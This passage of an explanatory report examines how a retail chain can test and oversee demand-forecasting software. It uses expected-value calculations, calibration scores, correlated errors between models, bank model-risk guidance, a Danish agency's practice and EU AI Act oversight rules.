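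The trial can still mislead her if the surge starts in the second week, or if the four shops aren't typical. Suppose it gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that the week's delay costs the chain 500 sales. If the surge comes, the chain earns $14,000 on 3,500 of the extra units and loses $2,000 clearing the other 500. The possible gain therefore falls from $16,000 to $12,000, while the possible loss is still $16,000. Since 31% of alarms are true, ordering only after a successful trial gains an average of

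0.3125 × 0.90 × $12,000 − 0.6875 × 0.10 × $16,000 = $2,275

per alarm, before the cost of the trial itself. The four shops need about 200 extra units, on which the chain can lose at most $800, so the trial is worth running.

The trial would be worth $3,400 without the delay. If waiting cut the possible gain below about $3,900, the trial would be worth nothing. This could easily happen with Christmas trees, or with a supplier that takes eight weeks to deliver. A telephone call that confirms a reason is worth $2,900, partly because it takes no time.

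An irreversible act can't be tried on a small scale first. The buyer can divide her order into small pieces, and a small mistake costs little and shows her how the large order would turn out. The officer can't test a strike on part of a lorry, and after the strike she has no decision left to make. The man with pneumonia may die if the doctor sends him home for even one night as a trial. She can keep him in hospital and watch him, as the officer can watch the lorry, but that is gathering evidence before acting rather than trying the act on a small scale. A hospital can introduce new software on one ward first, which is a small trial for the hospital, but each patient on that ward still takes the full risk.

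### Separate scores, input alerts and abstention

To keep a separate record of surprising forecasts, the chain has to define "surprising" in advance, for example as more than three times the past year's average. If staff decide afterwards which forecasts were surprising, they will probably remember mainly the ones that ended badly.

If the software gives probabilities, the chain can also check whether they are honest. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the software attaches a probability of 80% to every alarm. Its score on alarms is

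0.3125 × (1 − 0.80)² + 0.6875 × (0 − 0.80)² = 0.45

A forecast of 31% would have scored 0.21. But this overconfidence adds only about 0.007 to the average score across all 10,000 forecasts, so a chain that tracks only that average is unlikely to notice it.

An alert on the input data can stop a bad order in time, whereas scores arrive after the month is over. If the sales feed starts counting pieces instead of packs, recorded sales jump to 5,000 but takings stay at $10,000, so takings per unit fall from $10 to $2. In a real surge, takings rise with the units. An alert on takings per unit would catch the fault immediately, and setting it up wouldn't require any knowledge of the model. It would miss a fault that affected units and takings equally, such as a duplicated day of sales.

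The chain can also stop the software from issuing a forecast when the inputs look wrong. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple version at the Danish Business Authority, which registers Danish companies. One of the authority's neural networks checks scanned documents for the signatures of a company's founders. A tester found that the network accepted a picture of a wooden toy animal as a signed document. The authority then built a filter that checks whether an image shows a document before it reaches the network.

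Another warning sign is a forecast that changes when the data hasn't. *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025) examined how forecasts vary when a company retrains the same deep-learning model on the same inputs. For at least a tenth of the products, the forecasts varied by 10% or more, and in some cases by nearly 20%. Variation of this size can't turn 1,000 into 5,000, so if a retrained model forecasts 1,200, the buyer should disregard the 5,000. If it forecasts 4,600, she has learned only that the model responds consistently to its data, and the data may still be wrong.

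An abstention rule has to remove a larger share of the false alarms than of the true ones. Suppose one removes 150 of the month's 198 false alarms and 30 of the 90 true ones. Of the 108 alarms that remain, 60 are true, or 56%, so the chain should order on them. It would gain $192,000 a month, or $667 for each of the original 288 alarms. If the rule instead removed two thirds of both kinds, the remaining alarms would be true 31% of the time, as before. This is a real danger because a genuine surge also produces unusual data, so a rule that withholds forecasts whenever sales look strange may withhold them in the months when they would have been valuable. The chain should test any such rule on past alarms and decide what to order when it has no forecast, which can often be last year's figure.

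Slow changes are harder to catch than sudden ones. A case worker at the Danish authority told Asatiani and colleagues about bakeries that had committed a lot of fraud years earlier. Looking for bakeries no longer made sense, because the same people were now selling flowers or making computers. The authority chose to retrain its models in batches, rather than have them learn continuously from new cases, so that it could test each version. Between retrainings, the models may go out of date, but staff know which version they are using.

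### When two models make the same mistake

A second forecasting system could confirm or contradict the first. Suppose it also catches 90% of surges and raises false alarms in 2% of ordinary months. It would confirm 81 of the first system's 90 true alarms. How many of the 198 false ones it confirms depends on how often the two make the same mistake:

| Share of the first system's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms confirmed | Chance that a confirmed alarm is true | Value per alarm |
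|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 4 | 95% | $4,280 |
| 20% | 40 | 67% | $2,300 |
| 60% | 119 | 41% | $0 |

If the two systems' errors are independent, the second system is worth more than the telephone call. If it repeats more than 41% of the first system's false alarms, its agreement no longer justifies an order, and the chain has wasted its money on it. The two systems' overall accuracy is almost the same in every row, so the buyer can't tell from a vendor's accuracy figures which row applies to her. The chain can find out by checking its own records and counting how many of last month's false alarms both systems raised.

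Research on language models suggests that shared mistakes are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models may therefore get two that make the same mistakes.

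The overlap was even greater on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which one.

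Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much independent information such a panel contains. If k models have an average correlation φ between their errors, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, but people disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

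The evidence on forecasts is less clear. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But each error is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. Three forecasters who answered "about 50%" to everything would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misjudgement. The 0.77 therefore overstates how much the models had in common.

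Forecasts of COVID-19 cases made without language models show the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that averaging the 28 models in an American forecasting project would have cut the error by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. The actual combination cut it by 34%, which is still a useful improvement. A second opinion can therefore help even when errors aren't fully independent.

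Some recent models also share fewer errors than these results suggest. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used three leading models to check whether other AI systems' work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If overlap means the number of errors both models made divided by the number that at least one made, two models that each erred at random on 20% of items would overlap by 11%. The three models' errors may therefore not have been independent, but a second opinion from one of them would probably have been useful.

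In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts to test whether adding a second model as a reviewer catches more of them. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different company's model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by that other model, so the gain may have come simply from the other model being a better reviewer.

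A company choosing a second model should consider whether it makes different mistakes from the first, as well as how accurate it is. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone but the hardest to replace in a group of AI forecasters, because its forecasts were the least like the others'. In demand forecasting, *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) combines two very different types of model for the same reason and reports more stable forecasts. Combining models won't help if they both use the same faulty sales data. The buyer would then learn more from a cruder forecast based on separate data, such as the number of customers entering the shops.

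### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks have long used models that most of their staff can't follow, and their supervisors expect them to have someone whose job is to question those models. Supervisors call this effective challenge. The main American guidance on it was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

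The new version keeps the idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people who have the expertise to question a model, enough independence to be objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Someone who lacks any one of these can't do the job. A data scientist whose bonus depends on launching the model has the expertise but not the independence. An outside consultant may have both, but if managers can ignore her report, she has no influence.

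The challengers don't need to understand every calculation. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. It also recommends comparing forecasts with real outcomes and watching for several models that rely on the same data or assumptions, since one fault could then affect them all. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should still check how well the model performs. Banks normally validate a model before its first use, but if they need it urgently, they can limit its use or monitor it more closely until they have validated it. The chain might similarly limit new software to ordering twice the usual quantity.

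The guidance on "effective challenge" isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It would therefore cover a forecast from a conventional machine-learning model but not one from a language model, even though a language model's written reasons may not reflect how it produced the forecast. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about these newer systems.

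### The Danish Business Authority

The Danish authority that Asatiani and colleagues studied between August 2018 and January 2020 shows how an organisation can divide up its models so that staff can question them. The authority let staff use an opaque model to detect signatures because they could check its answer at a glance. If someone asked why the authority had rejected a document, a case worker could look at it and reply that nobody had signed it, without knowing what the neural network had calculated.

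Flagging possible fraud was different, because a case worker can't see at a glance whether a new company is fraudulent. The data scientists therefore rejected a deep neural network and chose a method that could at least show which factors mattered most. They reported that such choices usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Case workers could also change the threshold at which the model raised a flag, or mute the model. The team leader was surprised by how much this control helped staff accept the software. None of the models made a final decision about a citizen or a company.

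An order for 5,000 units is more like the fraud flag than the missing signature, because the buyer can't check it by looking. A chain that followed the Danish practice would use opaque software for routine orders, where a mistake costs little, and more readable software for large, surprising ones.

The Danish study is better evidence that such a system is workable than that it is accurate. It relies mainly on interviews with the people who built and used the models, one of the researchers had worked at the authority, and the article doesn't measure how much fraud the staff caught or missed. Letting staff mute a model is also risky, because people who overrule good advice, as the car-parts buyers did, could do even more damage by switching the model off.

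### The European rules and the reviewer who can't refuse

The European Union's AI Act makes duties like these legally binding for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The current transparency rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the companies that supply these systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate a system is and which foreseeable circumstances could change that. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly require a reason for each forecast.

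According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, disregard or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the requirement about automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the law focuses on providers and neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. The experiments with clinicians support the second criticism, since even explanations that exposed a biased model's reasoning did little to protect them.

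These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to introduce them in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the second group. Neither source names stock ordering as a high-risk use, so the buyer's software probably falls outside these rules.

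A reviewer with no time, no evidence and no authority to refuse would clearly not satisfy either standard, because both require authority. Effective challenge requires the influence to change things, and Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system "in any particular situation". A limit of two overrides per machine, which worked well for the vending company, might therefore be unlawful for a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

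Lack of time is less clearly a failure, because neither standard sets a minimum time. A regulator could argue that someone with ten seconds per case can't interpret the output and doesn't have the necessary support. The organisation could reply that Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". Lack of evidence raises a similar difficulty, because the EU rules require information about the system, but the buyer may need information about her customers, which the provider doesn't have. The American test for medical software is closer to her problem, because the test is whether a professional can review the basis for a particular recommendation.

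The bank standard also covers only the model, not each decision. A bank could have an excellent team challenge its model once a year and still let a clerk approve hundreds of its recommendations an hour. The chain needs to review both the model and individual decisions, and separating surprising forecasts from routine ones makes reviewing decisions practical. If buyers spent 20 minutes on each of 10,000 forecasts a month, the work would take more than 3,300 hours, or about 21 full-time staff. Spending the same time on each of the 288 alarms would take 96 hours.

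The chain can test whether that time is useful by putting forecasts with known faults among the alarms and counting how many the buyer rejects. If she approves 18 out of 20, the chain should find out whether she lacked the time, facts or confidence to reject them before giving her more training.
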